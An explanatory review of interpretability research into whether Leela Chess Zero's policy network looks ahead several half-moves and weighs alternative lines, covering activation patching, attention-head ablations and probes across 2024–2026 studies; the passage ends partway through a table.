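# How far ahead Leela Chess Zero's neural network looks, and whether it weighs alternative lines

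## The 2024 evidence that Leela's network looks three half-moves ahead

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a search procedure. It follows the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The search, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations. It runs the network on each new position it reaches and uses the resulting estimate to update the average for every move that led there. Moves with a high probability from the network, and moves with a good average so far, get more visits. The engine plays the move with the most visits.

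The network can also play without the search. A program runs it once on the current position and plays the move with the highest probability. The part of the network that produces these probabilities is the policy network. A bot that used only a Leela policy network reached blitz and rapid ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players and far above most amateurs.

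Strong human players rely partly on working out what will happen a few moves later, and so do hand-written chess programs. A policy network has no search tree when it chooses a move in a single pass. It might rely on many shallow rules (a knight fork, for example, is often good and easy to recognise), or it might have learned in training to do some of the looking ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues reported in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) that in hard tactical positions the network represents the move the player would make after the opponent's reply, and that its choice of the current move depends on that representation. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek reproduced the main experiments in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025).

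A half-move is one move by one player. The first half-move is the one the network is about to choose, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's follow-up. The papers call a half-move a "move", so their "third move" is the player's own second.

### The network

Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Leela's network keeps a vector for each of the board's 64 squares. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) explains that this suits chess because pieces act over long distances. Convolutional networks handle those distances poorly because each unit takes input from only a small neighbourhood, whereas attention can connect any square to any other.

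The version that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and, by their count, 109 million parameters, though Sandmann and colleagues put the same model at about 95 million. The network represents each square as a vector of 768 numbers. At the input, it encodes which piece stands on the square, some general facts such as castling rights, and which other squares a piece could reach from there in one move. Each layer updates all 64 vectors, first using 24 attention heads to move information between squares and then using a small feed-forward network to process each square separately.

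In its last step, the network computes a score for every pair of source and target squares, discards illegal moves, and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. Each score depends only on the final vectors of its two squares, so information about the current move must end up on that move's squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on those moves' squares, and they built their experiments around this guess.

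Jenner and colleagues made one change to the network. The original also takes in earlier positions of the game, which makes it awkward to test positions altered by hand, because an altered position has no game history. They fine-tuned the network to work without this history, and it was as strong as the original.

### The puzzles

One puzzle serves as a running example. White has a single winning move, a knight sacrifice on g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. This sequence, the best play for both sides, is called the principal variation. The square where a moving piece lands is its target square, so the target squares here are g6, g6 again and h4. The knight sacrifice makes sense only because of the rook move. So if the network looks ahead, information on h4 should affect whether it chooses the sacrifice.

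To collect many positions of this kind, Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has one winning move and an annotated principal variation of at least three half-moves. They filtered these with the help of a second, much weaker network called Little Demon 2, which has only 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

- Little Demon 2 gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's own moves in the principal variation, which suggests that simple rules are not enough to find them.
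- Leela's network gave at least 50% to each of those moves, so it solves the puzzle.
- Little Demon 2 gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply. The reply is then more or less forced, and there is one definite third half-move to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set. Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on the results of the later experiments. Sandmann and colleagues, who reused the method, put the two thresholds for the weak network at 5% and 70%.

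The selected puzzles are the positions most likely to need look-ahead, so even a very strong effect in them doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it does. They also left out puzzles that the network fails, because it is unclear which line the network might be representing in those. The filter also favoured sacrifices. The first two half-moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones.

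Erik Jenner offered a guess about other positions in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2024), *38.3 – Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*. He thinks the network probably always does some look-ahead, but that simpler rules often determine the move anyway, in which case disabling the look-ahead would change nothing.

### Patching one square at a time

Activation patching measures how much the network's output depends on one particular internal value. In the example, researchers first run the network on the original position and note the probability of the knight move to g6. Next, they run it on a corrupted position, a slightly altered copy in which the knight move is no longer good, and save all the internal vectors. Then they run the original position again, but at one layer they replace the vector of one square with the saved vector from the corrupted run and let the remaining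 layers finish. If the knight move loses most of its probability, the replaced vector held information that the network needed.

Jenner and colleagues searched for subtle alterations to each puzzle, because a careless one would change almost every vector and make every square look important. They generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it pushed the probability of the original best move below 10% in Leela's network while hardly changing Little Demon 2's assessment of that move. They also discarded alterations that made the position clearly better for the player, since these often just create an even stronger move. From the remaining candidates, they chose the one that changed Little Demon 2's output least. Such a change should affect a look-ahead mechanism but have little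 effect on a shallow rule.

They measured the effect as a log odds reduction. A move with probability p has log odds of log(p/(1−p)), using the natural logarithm. At 50%, the odds are 1 and the log odds are 0. A reduction of 1.88 brings the log odds to −1.88, which corresponds to odds of about 0.153 and a probability of about 13% (0.153/1.153). The same reduction lowers the probability by less if the network was more confident at the start, for example from 90% to about 58%.

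In the early layers, the corrupted square (h6 in the example) has the largest effect, because the two boards differ only there. In the late layers, the target square of the first half-move (g6) has the largest effect, because the network computes the move's score from that square. In between, around layers 10 and 11, the target square of the third half-move (h4) also has a large effect, which the architecture gives no reason to expect.

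Across all the puzzles, patching the third half-move's target square at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues found the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than these three, then averaged those maxima. This is a demanding comparison because it chooses the square after the effects are known. The average was only 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 37%.

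The effects vary a good deal around the average. Jenner told Filan that they tend to be large where they occur, but that some puzzles show none, even after the filtering. He and his colleagues could explain many of these cases when they examined them by hand, though he granted that this perhaps should not convince readers.

### Attention heads

If information about the rook move is stored on h4, it has to reach g6, where the network uses it to choose the current move. Attention heads move information between squares. Each head has a 64-by-64 table of weights, and each entry sets how much one square (the query) takes in from another (the key).

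Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn, and head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 entries was the one that moves information from the third half-move's target square to the first's. In the example, that entry has g6 as the query and h4 as the key. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time".

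They tested this with zero ablation, which means setting a chosen weight or activation to zero to see what depends on it. When they set only that entry to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to take its probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero all at once had a much smaller effect. The single entry's effect is striking given that the network has roughly 1.5 million attention entries, although in the large majority of puzzles the reduction stayed below 1.5. The same information may well travel by other routes too.

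All the effects that Jenner and colleagues measured are weaker in puzzles where the first two half-moves land on different squares. For L12H12, the comparison even reverses in these puzzles, with zeroing the other 4,095 entries doing more damage than zeroing the one. The finding about this head therefore applies mainly to puzzles in which the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to.

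A second group of heads seems to work in the other direction, from the third half-move to what follows it. The attention pattern in each of these heads closely resembles the way a particular piece moves. A "knight head", for example, links each square to the squares a knight could reach from it. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns in random positions and identified 22 knight, 27 bishop and 29 rook heads, which they called piece movement heads. They suspected that the network uses these heads, among other things, to work out what a piece would do once it reached its future square.

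Jenner and colleagues again used an ablation. If the third half-move is a rook move to h4, they set to zero every entry through which a rook head carries information out of h4, except the entry that leads back to the rook's starting square. The network can then still represent the rook move, but it can no longer use this route to work out the consequences. They tested only puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the third half-move, so that there were consequences to work out. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. The same ablation in the heads for other pieces, or on a random square, had little effect.

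This effect is much more common than that of the single L12H12 entry, but the intervention is also much larger. With 29 rook heads, it removes some 1,800 entries. Jenner and colleagues add that piece movement heads probably serve many simpler purposes too, so part of the damage may be unrelated to look-ahead.

### Reading the move with a probe

Patching and ablation show that the network depends on information at the third half-move's target square, but they don't show that this information identifies the move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a given fact from the network's activations while the network stays fixed.

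Their probe imitates the way L12H12 computes its attention. It starts from the target square of the first half-move, which one can get from the network's own output, and gives every square y on the board a score:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_g6) + c

Here h_y is the network's vector for square y, h_g6 is its vector for g6, and U, V and c are the probe's learned parameters. U and V each shrink a vector from 768 numbers to 32. The probe predicts the square with the highest score, which should be h4 in the example. A second probe of the same form then predicts the square the piece comes from.

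Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the first probe predicted the correct target square in 92% of cases. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. That is well above guessing among 64 squares, presumably because even a random network passes on some information about the position. What the trained network has computed would explain the rest of the 92%.

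A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. Jenner told Filan that if the probe were the only evidence, he would be "pretty worried" about any claim of how the network works. Subtracting the direction the probe found often damaged the network's play, but random changes to the activations did similar damage. The group also had no experiment in which inserting a different future move made the network change its choice to match.

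The interventions, by contrast, show dependence but do not by themselves show that look-ahead explains it. A network that had merely stored many tactical patterns, including one for playing the knight sacrifice whenever a rook can safely reach h4, would also depend on information about h4, so patching that square would hurt its performance too. Patching alone cannot rule this out. The results on attention heads make the crudest version of this objection less plausible, because L12H12 and the piece movement heads play similar roles across many puzzles with different pieces on different squares. They do not show how general the mechanism is. In the first version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues reasonably described their findings as "an existence proof" of learned look-ahead.

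### What remained open at the end of 2024

The experiments tracked only one future move by the player, the third half-move. The ablation of piece movement heads suggests that what happens after that also matters in longer puzzles, but it does not identify any later move. Cruz (2025) examined the fifth and seventh half-moves in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*.

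Looking ahead from the knight sacrifice to the rook's checkmate requires considering the pawn capture in between, but patching showed no unusual importance for the squares of this second half-move, the opponent's reply. This is hard to see in most of the puzzles, where the first two half-moves share a target square, but Jenner and colleagues found the same result in the puzzles where the target squares differ. They suggested that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that the patch may remove the opponent's best reply, which would not make the player's first move look worse.

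Researchers also did not know whether the network represents more than one line. The puzzle selection had removed most positions with several good continuations, so that there would be a single future move to look for. Jenner and colleagues therefore used the term "look-ahead" and reserved "search" for comparing different lines, which they had not tested for. Jenner told Filan that even along a single line, they could not tell in which order the computation runs. The network might start from an attractive checkmate and find the move that prepares it, or it might start from several candidate moves and judge each by its best follow-up.

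## The 2025 search for the fifth and seventh half-moves

Jenner and colleagues followed a line of play only as far as the third half-move. In May 2025 Cruz posted a study that applied their methods to longer puzzles, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it the same year. Cruz writes in the abstract that the network can process information about the board "up to seven moves ahead". This means the seventh half-move, which is the player's own fourth move, although a chess player would take it to mean seven turns for each side. The count starts with the half-move that the network is about to choose, so the seventh comes only six half-moves later.

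Cruz studied the same network, in the version that works without game history, using the same techniques: patching, ablation and probes. The main new difficulty was that longer lines come in many more varieties.

### Labelling the puzzles

The effects in the 2024 experiments were weaker when the first two half-moves landed on different squares. An average over all puzzles hides such differences, and the target squares of five or seven half-moves can coincide in many more ways. Cruz therefore sorted the puzzles by their pattern of target squares and analysed each group, or puzzle set, separately.

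The label of a puzzle set has one digit for each half-move. The first half-move gets the digit 1. A later half-move that lands on the same square as an earlier one gets the same digit, and any other gets the next unused digit.

- In set 112, the player moves a piece to square 1, the opponent captures it there (1 again), and the player then moves to a new square, 2. The knight sacrifice belongs here, with g6 as square 1 and h4 as square 2.
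- In set 123, the player moves to square 1, the opponent replies on square 2, and the player continues on square 3.
- In set 11223, the player moves to square 1 and the opponent captures there. The player then moves another piece to square 2, the opponent captures that one too, and the player's fifth half-move lands on square 3.

Sorting the puzzles this way also shows where patching cannot give a clear answer. In set 11231, the fifth half-move lands on the same square as the first, so a patch there disturbs information about both. Cruz left such sets out of the main comparison.

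The labels ignore the squares that pieces start from. To check that this didn't distort the results, Cruz split set 112 into smaller groups according to how the starting squares coincided with other squares in the line. The effects were much the same in each group, and patching the starting squares had almost no effect. Cruz also sorted puzzles by their full length, so the results for 112 no longer included puzzles from set 11234, which had been counted there in 2024.

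### The puzzles

For lines of three and five half-moves, Cruz reused the roughly 22,000 puzzles from 2024. Few of those have a seventh half-move, so Cruz went back to the Lichess database, which by then held about four million puzzles, and collected about 2,200 with exactly seven half-moves. The seventh half-move had to land on a square that none of the player's earlier moves had used.

Cruz had to loosen the filters to get even this many puzzles. In the reused puzzles, according to Cruz, the weaker network gives the solution's first move a probability below 5%. For the new puzzles, Cruz allowed up to 20%. Cruz also dropped the requirement that the weaker network find the opponent's first reply.

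Another difference, which may matter more, is that the 2024 filter applied the 50% threshold for Leela's network to all of the player's moves, while the filter Cruz describes for the new puzzles applies it only to the first three half-moves. The new filter therefore does not ensure that the network would find the fifth or seventh half-move, even after the earlier moves have been played.

There are five conceivable patterns of target squares for three half-moves, 52 for five and 877 for seven. The rules of chess make many of them impossible or very rare, but 2,200 puzzles still spread thinly over the rest. Cruz analysed only sets with at least 50 puzzles, which left many of the seven-half-move patterns untested.

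### Patching the fifth target square

In most of the five-half-move sets, patching the fifth target square made the network less likely to choose the correct first move. The effect was strong in set 11223, moderate in 11234 and barely visible in 11233. Cruz plots these effects as curves but gives no averages, so they cannot be compared precisely with the 2024 figure of 1.88 for the third target square.

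These three sets differ only in their last two half-moves. Cruz noticed that the same difference seemed to matter elsewhere, and proposed that the effect of patching a target square depends on the three half-moves that end there: the player's previous move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. With different letters standing for different squares, there are three patterns to compare:

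- **ACC:** the opponent's piece lands on a new square and the player captures it there.
- **ABC:** all three half-moves land on different squares.
- **AAC:** the opponent captures the piece that the player has just moved, and the player continues on another square.

The hypothesis is that the effect is smallest for ACC, larger for ABC and largest for AAC, wherever the pattern falls in the line. Cruz's main comparisons follow.

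| Patched target square | ACC | ABC | AAC | Order of the effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 122 | 123 | 112 | as predicted |
| Fifth | 11122 | 11123 | 11112 | as predicted |
| Fifth | 11233 | 11234 | 11223 | as predicted |
| Fifth | 12344 | 12345 | 12334 | as predicted |
| Seventh | 1123344 | 1123345 | 1123334 | ACC smallest, the other two about equal |
| Seventh | 1123455 | 1123456 | 1123445 | ACC smallest, the other two about equal |

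The agreement for the fifth half-move is fairly impressive. Three effects can fall in six orders, so if the pattern made no difference, each of the three rows for the fifth half-move would match the order in the first row one time in six, and all three would match only once in 216. The rows also contain different puzzles.

However, this calculation overstates the evidence for the pattern, because Cruz found the pattern in the same charts used to support it. With so many sets, another way of grouping them might have looked just as orderly by chance. Cruz answers the worry about selective examples by noting that the analysis covered every set with enough puzzles. That rules out picking favourable sets, but the hypothesis still needs to be tested on new puzzles.

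The hypothesis also fits the results less well in the middle of a line. Cruz compared the effects of the third target square in longer puzzles with matching endings. The predicted order held in several comparisons (for instance, the effect was larger in 11234 than in 12345), but sets 12223, 12334 and 11223 showed about the same effect even though their first three half-moves follow three different patterns.

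In an ACC pattern, the piece that the player will capture has not yet reached the target square, so the network may store the relevant information at that piece's current square. Patching the target square would then do little, which could explain the weak effects in ACC sets but not the difference between ABC and AAC.

### Reading the line with probes

Cruz trained probes to predict the target square of each half-move. For set 12345, the probes were accurate for both players' moves, and usually most accurate around layer 13. Accuracy fell as the half-move became more distant, except that the probes predicted the fourth half-move, the opponent's second reply, less accurately than the fifth, which is the player's.

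This is odd if the network works through the line in order, because the fifth half-move depends on the fourth. The network might work out the fifth some other way, or it might store the fourth, the opponent's move, in a form or place that this kind of probe misses, and the result does not show which.

The probes could decode the opponent's moves, but patching those moves' target squares had little effect in any set where the squares differed from the player's. Both results could hold if the network represents the opponent's reply but makes little use of it.

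The network may also use the reply in a way that patching one square does not reveal. If it keeps the information on several squares, patching one square leaves the other copies intact. A patch can also only have an effect where the original and corrupted positions differ. If Black would still take the knight on g6 in the corrupted position, the replacement vector would contain the same reply, and the patch would not remove that information however much the network relied on it. A better test would use corrupted positions in which the opponent's best reply changes.

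The probe may instead be learning to predict some of the replies itself. Cruz found that probes on a network with random weights did notably better on the first and second half-moves than on later ones, and suggests that common patterns in chess openings may explain this. A random network has learned nothing about openings, but a probe trained on its activations can still learn regularities in the puzzles, such as which pieces tend to get captured. High accuracy on the opponent's first reply therefore means less on its own, and should be compared with accuracy on the random network.

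### The route from the fifth half-move to the first

In 2024, the head L12H12 stood out because it carried information from the third target square to the first. Cruz patched the heads again within each puzzle set. Among the three-half-move sets, the largest effect came from patching L12H12 in set 112, which reduced the log odds by 0.73, enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 33%. L12H12 had a smaller effect in the other sets of this length, and no single head had a strong effect in sets 122 and 123.

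Cruz then used zero ablation to find which squares L12H12 connects in longer puzzles. In sets 11223 and 11112, where the fifth half-move completes an AAC pattern, the head carries information from the fifth target square directly to the first. It does so less in 11234, an ABC case. In 11223 and 12223, it also carries information from the fifth target square to the third. When a line contains the AAC pattern twice, as in 11223, the later occurrence tends to take precedence, and the link from the third target square to the first is weaker than in similar sets.

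These links are the best evidence that the fifth half-move matters. A patch on the fifth target square could have an effect unrelated to a future move, for example because an important enemy piece stands there. That would less easily explain why cutting the single connection from that square to the square of the current move also hurts, or why the same head makes the corresponding connection for the third half-move. Together with the patching results, the links are good evidence that the network uses information about the player's third move in many of these puzzles. They do not show that it calculates the line step by step, and Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish "true planning" from sophisticated pattern matching.

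L12H12 does not always behave as the hypothesis predicts. In set 12334, the fifth half-move completes an AAC pattern, so the head should carry information from the fifth target square, but it mainly connects the third to the first. In set 12344, the first three half-moves form an ABC pattern, which should produce at least a modest link from the third square to the first, but Cruz found none. The patching results for set 12334 in the table above do match the prediction, so if the fifth half-move influences the current one there, the information probably travels by a route other than L12H12.

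### Positions with and without checkmate

Cruz also split the sets by whether the line ends in checkmate. L12H12 matters more in the mating puzzles, both in set 112 and in the five-half-move sets tested. Some such difference would appear even without a specialised head. The first move of a mating line may be worthless unless the mate works, so losing information about the final move should do more damage.

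Another head, L12H17, instead tends to matter more in puzzles without mate, which general damage to the network would not explain. This contrast supports Cruz's view that the network handles mating and non-mating positions partly by different means. It also means that averaging over both kinds of puzzle can make a head look moderately useful in both when most of its effect comes from one.

Head L12H17 matters little in three-half-move puzzles. In the longer sets where it does matter, it almost exclusively carries information from the third target square to the first, so it adds little to the evidence about the fifth half-move. Cruz describes it as most active in sets that begin with a capture on the first target square and whose fourth and fifth half-moves land on different squares, especially if the fifth returns to the first square, as in 11231. This description is incomplete at best, because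 patching the head also has a strong effect in sets 11222 and 12223, which don't fit it.

L13H3 makes the same connection from the third target square to the first, with a smaller effect. It seems to contribute mainly in sets such as 11223 and 11233. The role of L11H10 and L11H13 is unclear. Patching them has an effect in sets where the line keeps returning to one square, such as 111 and 11111, but cutting their connections between the target squares does very little. Sandmann and colleagues later tested all four heads on a different selection of puzzles, cutting only the link from the third target square to the first. They also found an effect for L12H17 and L13H3, but none for L11H10 and L11H13.

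### The seventh half-move

The same three kinds of evidence exist for the seventh half-move, but all are much weaker. In most of the sets that Cruz could test, patching the seventh target square has a small effect, which varies considerably in size between sets. For set 1123456, in which the only repeated square is the opponent's first capture, Cruz describes the effect as "non-negligible but relatively small". In this set, a probe identifies the seventh target square only slightly better from Leela's network than from a network with random weights.

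L12H12 carries some information from the seventh target square to the first in sets 1123334, 1111234 and 1123456, but again the effect is small. In most of the other seven-half-move sets, the head mainly connects the third and fifth target squares to the first. In sets 1112345 and 1234567, Cruz could not identify the squares it connects.

Cruz examined several possible connections in each of many sets, some of which may have contained little more than 50 puzzles, so a few weak positive results could arise by chance. The filter was also looser than the one used for the 2024 puzzles. It allowed puzzles where the weaker network already gave the solution a probability of up to 20%, so simple rules may contribute more to finding the solution than they did in 2024.

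The same design could also hide a real effect. If the network would not find the player's fourth move even when the position arose, there is no reason to expect it to represent that move in advance. Removing the condition on the opponent's reply may also have let in lines where the opponent could easily have replied differently. The probe had fewer puzzles to learn from, since the whole collection is about a tenth the size of the 2024 one, while a probe of the 2024 design has about 49,000 parameters in its two matrices. The shortage of puzzles may lower accuracy overall, but it cannot explain why accuracy falls with distance within a single set.

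Cruz concludes that the seventh half-move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The results are consistent with that, but they do not show where the limit is. They give a reasonable hint that the network contains some information about the player's fourth move and that this information sometimes affects the first move. Finding the limit would require more long puzzles in which the network demonstrably finds all of the player's moves.

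## Whether the network weighs more than one line

The experiments on the fifth and seventh half-moves follow a single line of play. A player who calculates usually also considers the line after a different first move, and chooses the move with the better line. Search programs do the same. Jenner and colleagues had left open whether Leela's network does this too, and their results started a dispute about how close the network comes to searching.

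### Look-ahead, search and pattern recognition

In a June 2024 post on the forum LessWrong about his work with colleagues, Jenner described how a network could look ahead without comparing lines. It might follow one promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on a move that looks generally safe. Jenner strongly suspected that Leela's network does sometimes compare lines, but he had only anecdotal evidence.

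One commenter objected that even "look-ahead" was too strong a term, because the network may have learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. In the running example, the network could first learn that the knight sacrifice on g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, White controls g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards the mating square h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check. Patching h4 would also hurt a network that relied on such patterns.

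In the commenter's view, a network that recognises patterns would need training examples of an exception such as the block on h6, but one that calculates would not. The calculating network could find the block by combining what it has learned about rook checks and bishop moves.

Jenner replied that there are many steps between these extremes. A network might learn the exception for these exact squares only, for rook mates anywhere on the h-file, for all rook mates, or even for attacks that trap a queen. He guessed that Leela falls somewhere in the middle, partly because it uses the same attention heads in many different positions.

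The commenter then proposed a thought experiment in which a network is trained both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates. The checkmate examples leave out one tactical motif, but the network still learns to play it. If the network calculates, it should also be able to predict the mate by following its own moves to the end. The commenter expected it to fail. Jenner expected it to succeed for a narrow motif and was less sure about broad ones. He also thought success was more likely the more computation the two tasks shared. That sharing makes the test less decisive, because knowledge could pass from one task to the other through the shared layers without any calculation.

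This disagreement is about how the network arrives at a line. Whether it tracks several lines is a separate question and easier to test. Another commenter suggested looking for moves that the network considers in parallel, reasoning that a network able to follow one line in a single pass should have the capacity to follow more.

Jenner told Filan that his group had briefly tried something similar on a few puzzles in which either of two first moves starts a mating attack. The group intervened on these moves inside the network and watched its estimate of who would win. When they disrupted only one move, the estimate stayed high. When they disrupted both, it fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Jenner compared this to taking a maximum or a logical "or", since one working mate is enough to win. The group never published the test because they had no easy way to find many such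 puzzles.

A network that judges a position by its best line would behave like this, but so would a much simpler one that only adds up favourable signs. In an invented example, each of two mating patterns adds 4 to the log odds of winning, which are otherwise 0. The estimated chance of winning is then 99.97% with both patterns, 98.2% with one and 50% with neither. One pattern gives nearly the same estimate as two, so the sum looks like an "or".

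### Puzzles with two candidate lines

Cruz turned the idea into a larger experiment. It needed positions in which the network divides most of its probability between two first moves, each with a clear continuation. These two lines are branch A, which starts with the move the network rates higher, and branch B. The player's two moves in branch A land on squares 1A and 3A, and those in branch B on 1B and 3B. A puzzle had to meet these conditions:

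- The solution is three half-moves long and does not end in checkmate, since the network seems to handle mating positions differently.
- The network gives each of the two first moves at least 30%.
- After either first move, it gives at least 70% to one reply and then at least 70% to one follow-up.
- 1A, 3A, 1B and 3B are four different squares, and the opponent's replies land on other squares than the follow-ups.
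- One of the two branches is the puzzle's solution, and the weaker network gives its first move no more than 5%.
- The weaker network is confident about the opponent's reply, with a threshold of 70%.

These filters cut the 4,062,423 puzzles in the Lichess database to 609, or about one in 6,700.

Each corrupted position also had to keep the first moves of both branches legal while making the network much less likely to choose either. If the alteration had spoiled only branch B, patches from the corrupted position might have favoured branch A for that reason alone.

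Cruz again sorted the puzzles by their target squares, this time with a label covering both branches. In set 123425, for example, branch A uses squares 1, 2 and 3, and branch B uses 4, 2 and 5, so the opponent replies on the same square in both. The four sets in the plots hold 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, a total of 267, which is less than half of the collection. Two of the sets are smaller than the minimum of 50 used in the other experiments.

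In these sets, patching 1B consistently made A's first move more likely, and patching 1A did the same for B's. Patching 3B also often made A's first move more likely, and patching 3A often did the same for B's. The effects of patching 1B and 3B seemed largest in the sets where the head L12H12, which carries information from later target squares to the first, matters most. All the effects had a smaller range than in puzzles with one clear line. Cruz attributes this largely to probability being split between the two first moves, and adds that in half to two thirds of the puzzles these moves were noticeably unequal to begin with.

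Zero ablation of L12H12 gave similar results. The head moves information from 3A to 1A and from 3B to 1B, but little between the two branches. It also tends to carry information for the line that solves the puzzle even when the network prefers another move, as long as the opponent captures on the first target square in that line. Activity in this head is therefore not enough to determine which move the network prefers.

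### How much the patching results imply

Cruz concludes that the network considers several sequences of moves at once. Part of the evidence, however, follows from how the network calculates probabilities. It turns its scores for moves into positive weights and divides each by their sum, so the probabilities add up to one. Lowering one move's score therefore raises the probabilities of the others, even if their scores stay the same.

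In an invented position, the network gives A's first move 45%, B's first move 45%, and all other moves 10% together. A patch halves the weight of B's move and changes nothing else. The weights are now 45, 22.5 and 10, which add up to 77.5, so the probability of A's move rises to 45/77.5, or 58%, even though the network's assessment of A has not changed. The log odds of A's move rise from −0.20 to 0.33, which a plot would show as a log odds reduction of −0.53.

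This is the only possible explanation for patches on 1B in the final layer, because the score of A's first move depends only on the final vectors of its own two squares, and 1B is neither of them. Information patched in earlier layers could still spread to A's squares, but the result for 1B gives no reason to think that it does. That result mainly confirms that the network stores information about a move on the move's target square.

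The result for 3B is more informative because the architecture gives no reason why the target square of B's follow-up should matter for the current choice. Information stored on 3B probably supports B's first move, so removing it with a patch lowers the weight on that move and raises the weight on A's. The same holds for 3A and A's first move, so the network seems to hold information about two continuations in the same pass and use each to support its own first move. This goes beyond what the 2024 experiments showed, although the evidence comes from a few small sets and the effect appears "often" rather than always.

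A change in the log odds does not show that the network compares how the two lines end. The network may score each first move independently and combine the scores only in the final division. That could still count as a simple comparison if each score reflected how good its line's outcome is, but the scores might instead reflect how familiar or forceful each line looks. Log odds cannot distinguish these cases, because they change whenever either score changes. A better test would be to patch 3B and measure the raw score of A's first move. If that score changed, information about B's line would be reaching the assessment of A before the final division; otherwise, the network would be scoring the lines separately.

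The choice of puzzles further limits the conclusion. A Lichess puzzle has one winning move, and one branch has to be the solution, so the other branch normally starts with a worse move. The filter keeps only puzzles in which the network gives both moves a probability of at least 30%. If the network does compare outcomes, the filter selects positions in which the comparison has not worked well and removes those in which it has produced a clear winner.

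There is also some evidence that the network's choice of move can conflict with its own estimate of the outcome. Sandmann and colleagues examined forgotten puzzles, in which the correct move is the network's top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. In 97.0% of cases, the network's win estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. However, the network makes that estimate in a new pass on the position after the move, so the information may not have been available when it chose.

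Search in chess also has to branch over the opponent's replies, because a move is only as good as its result against the best defence. The two-branch experiment leaves this out by design. For each first move, the network gives one reply a probability of at least 70%, and the experiment doesn't use patching to test what happens when a second defence becomes attractive.

The experiment also doesn't settle the dispute about pattern recognition. Cruz argues that look-ahead would predict a switch to the other line, but a network with two stored patterns, one that requires a free square at 3A and another that requires one at 3B, would switch in the same way. Cruz suggests testing the network on positions unlike those in its training data, or on chess with slightly altered rules. Either test would address the commenter's criterion of new situations more directly than further patching on ordinary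 puzzles.

Research on another game suggests what stronger evidence could look like. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. That network appears to extend several plans at once, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the plans improve when it gets extra computing time before it acts. Leela's network has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot take extra time, but researchers could still look for a line that is present in one layer and gone in a later one because the network has found a refutation. The two-branch experiment did not look for this.

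### Positions with two checkmates

The two-branch puzzles exclude checkmates. To see what L12H12 does when two different first moves both force mate on the player's next move, Cruz also looked for such puzzles among the four million on Lichess, but found none. One explanation Cruz offers is that these positions are extremely rare and never appeared in the network's training. The simpler explanation is that Lichess puzzles are supposed to have only one winning move.

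Cruz therefore built some positions by hand and shows two of them, the second a modified version of the first. In the first, the network chooses neither mate, and L12H12 attends only weakly to the relevant squares. The second makes the competing rook moves less attractive. The network then prefers the mates, and L12H12 attends to their squares much more strongly.

Here, attention head L12H12 links the target square of each mating move to the first target square of its own line, as expected, but also to that of the other line. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network evaluates several winning lines together, but two closely related positions are too few to support that. The head may link any square where a mate looks possible to any square where a sacrifice looks possible, even if they belong to different lines. In that case, the links between lines would result from mixing them up rather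 than comparing them.

In ten of the existing puzzles, the first two half-moves are the same but the player can then mate in two ways. Both mates support the same first move, and L12H12 contributes relatively little in these puzzles. If either mate is enough, the network should depend less on the information about each one. This would fit the "or" that Jenner described, but ten puzzles are only weak evidence.

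### Separate pathways in a newer network

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how the computations behind different candidate moves relate to each other. They used BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network that also has 15 layers but represents each square with 1,024 numbers instead of 768.

They trained simpler modules to imitate each attention and feed-forward step of the network. Each module describes what happens on a square with 30 active features out of 16,384. Many features have a recognisable meaning; one, for example, marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank. To find the features behind a move, Lin and colleagues removed the contribution of one feature at a time and measured the change in the move's probability. The most influential features and the links between them form the move's "reasoning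 pathway". They then compared the pathways of the network's two most likely moves, using three measures:

- **Path overlap** is the number of features that appear in both pathways, divided by the number that appear in at least one. Each pathway here consists of its 100 most influential features.
- **Path cohesion** is the average relative change in a later feature after the removal of an earlier feature from the same pathway.
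- **Path coupling** is the same average for pairs with one feature from each pathway.

The last column of the table converts the mean overlap into an approximate number of shared features.

| Positions | Mean path overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
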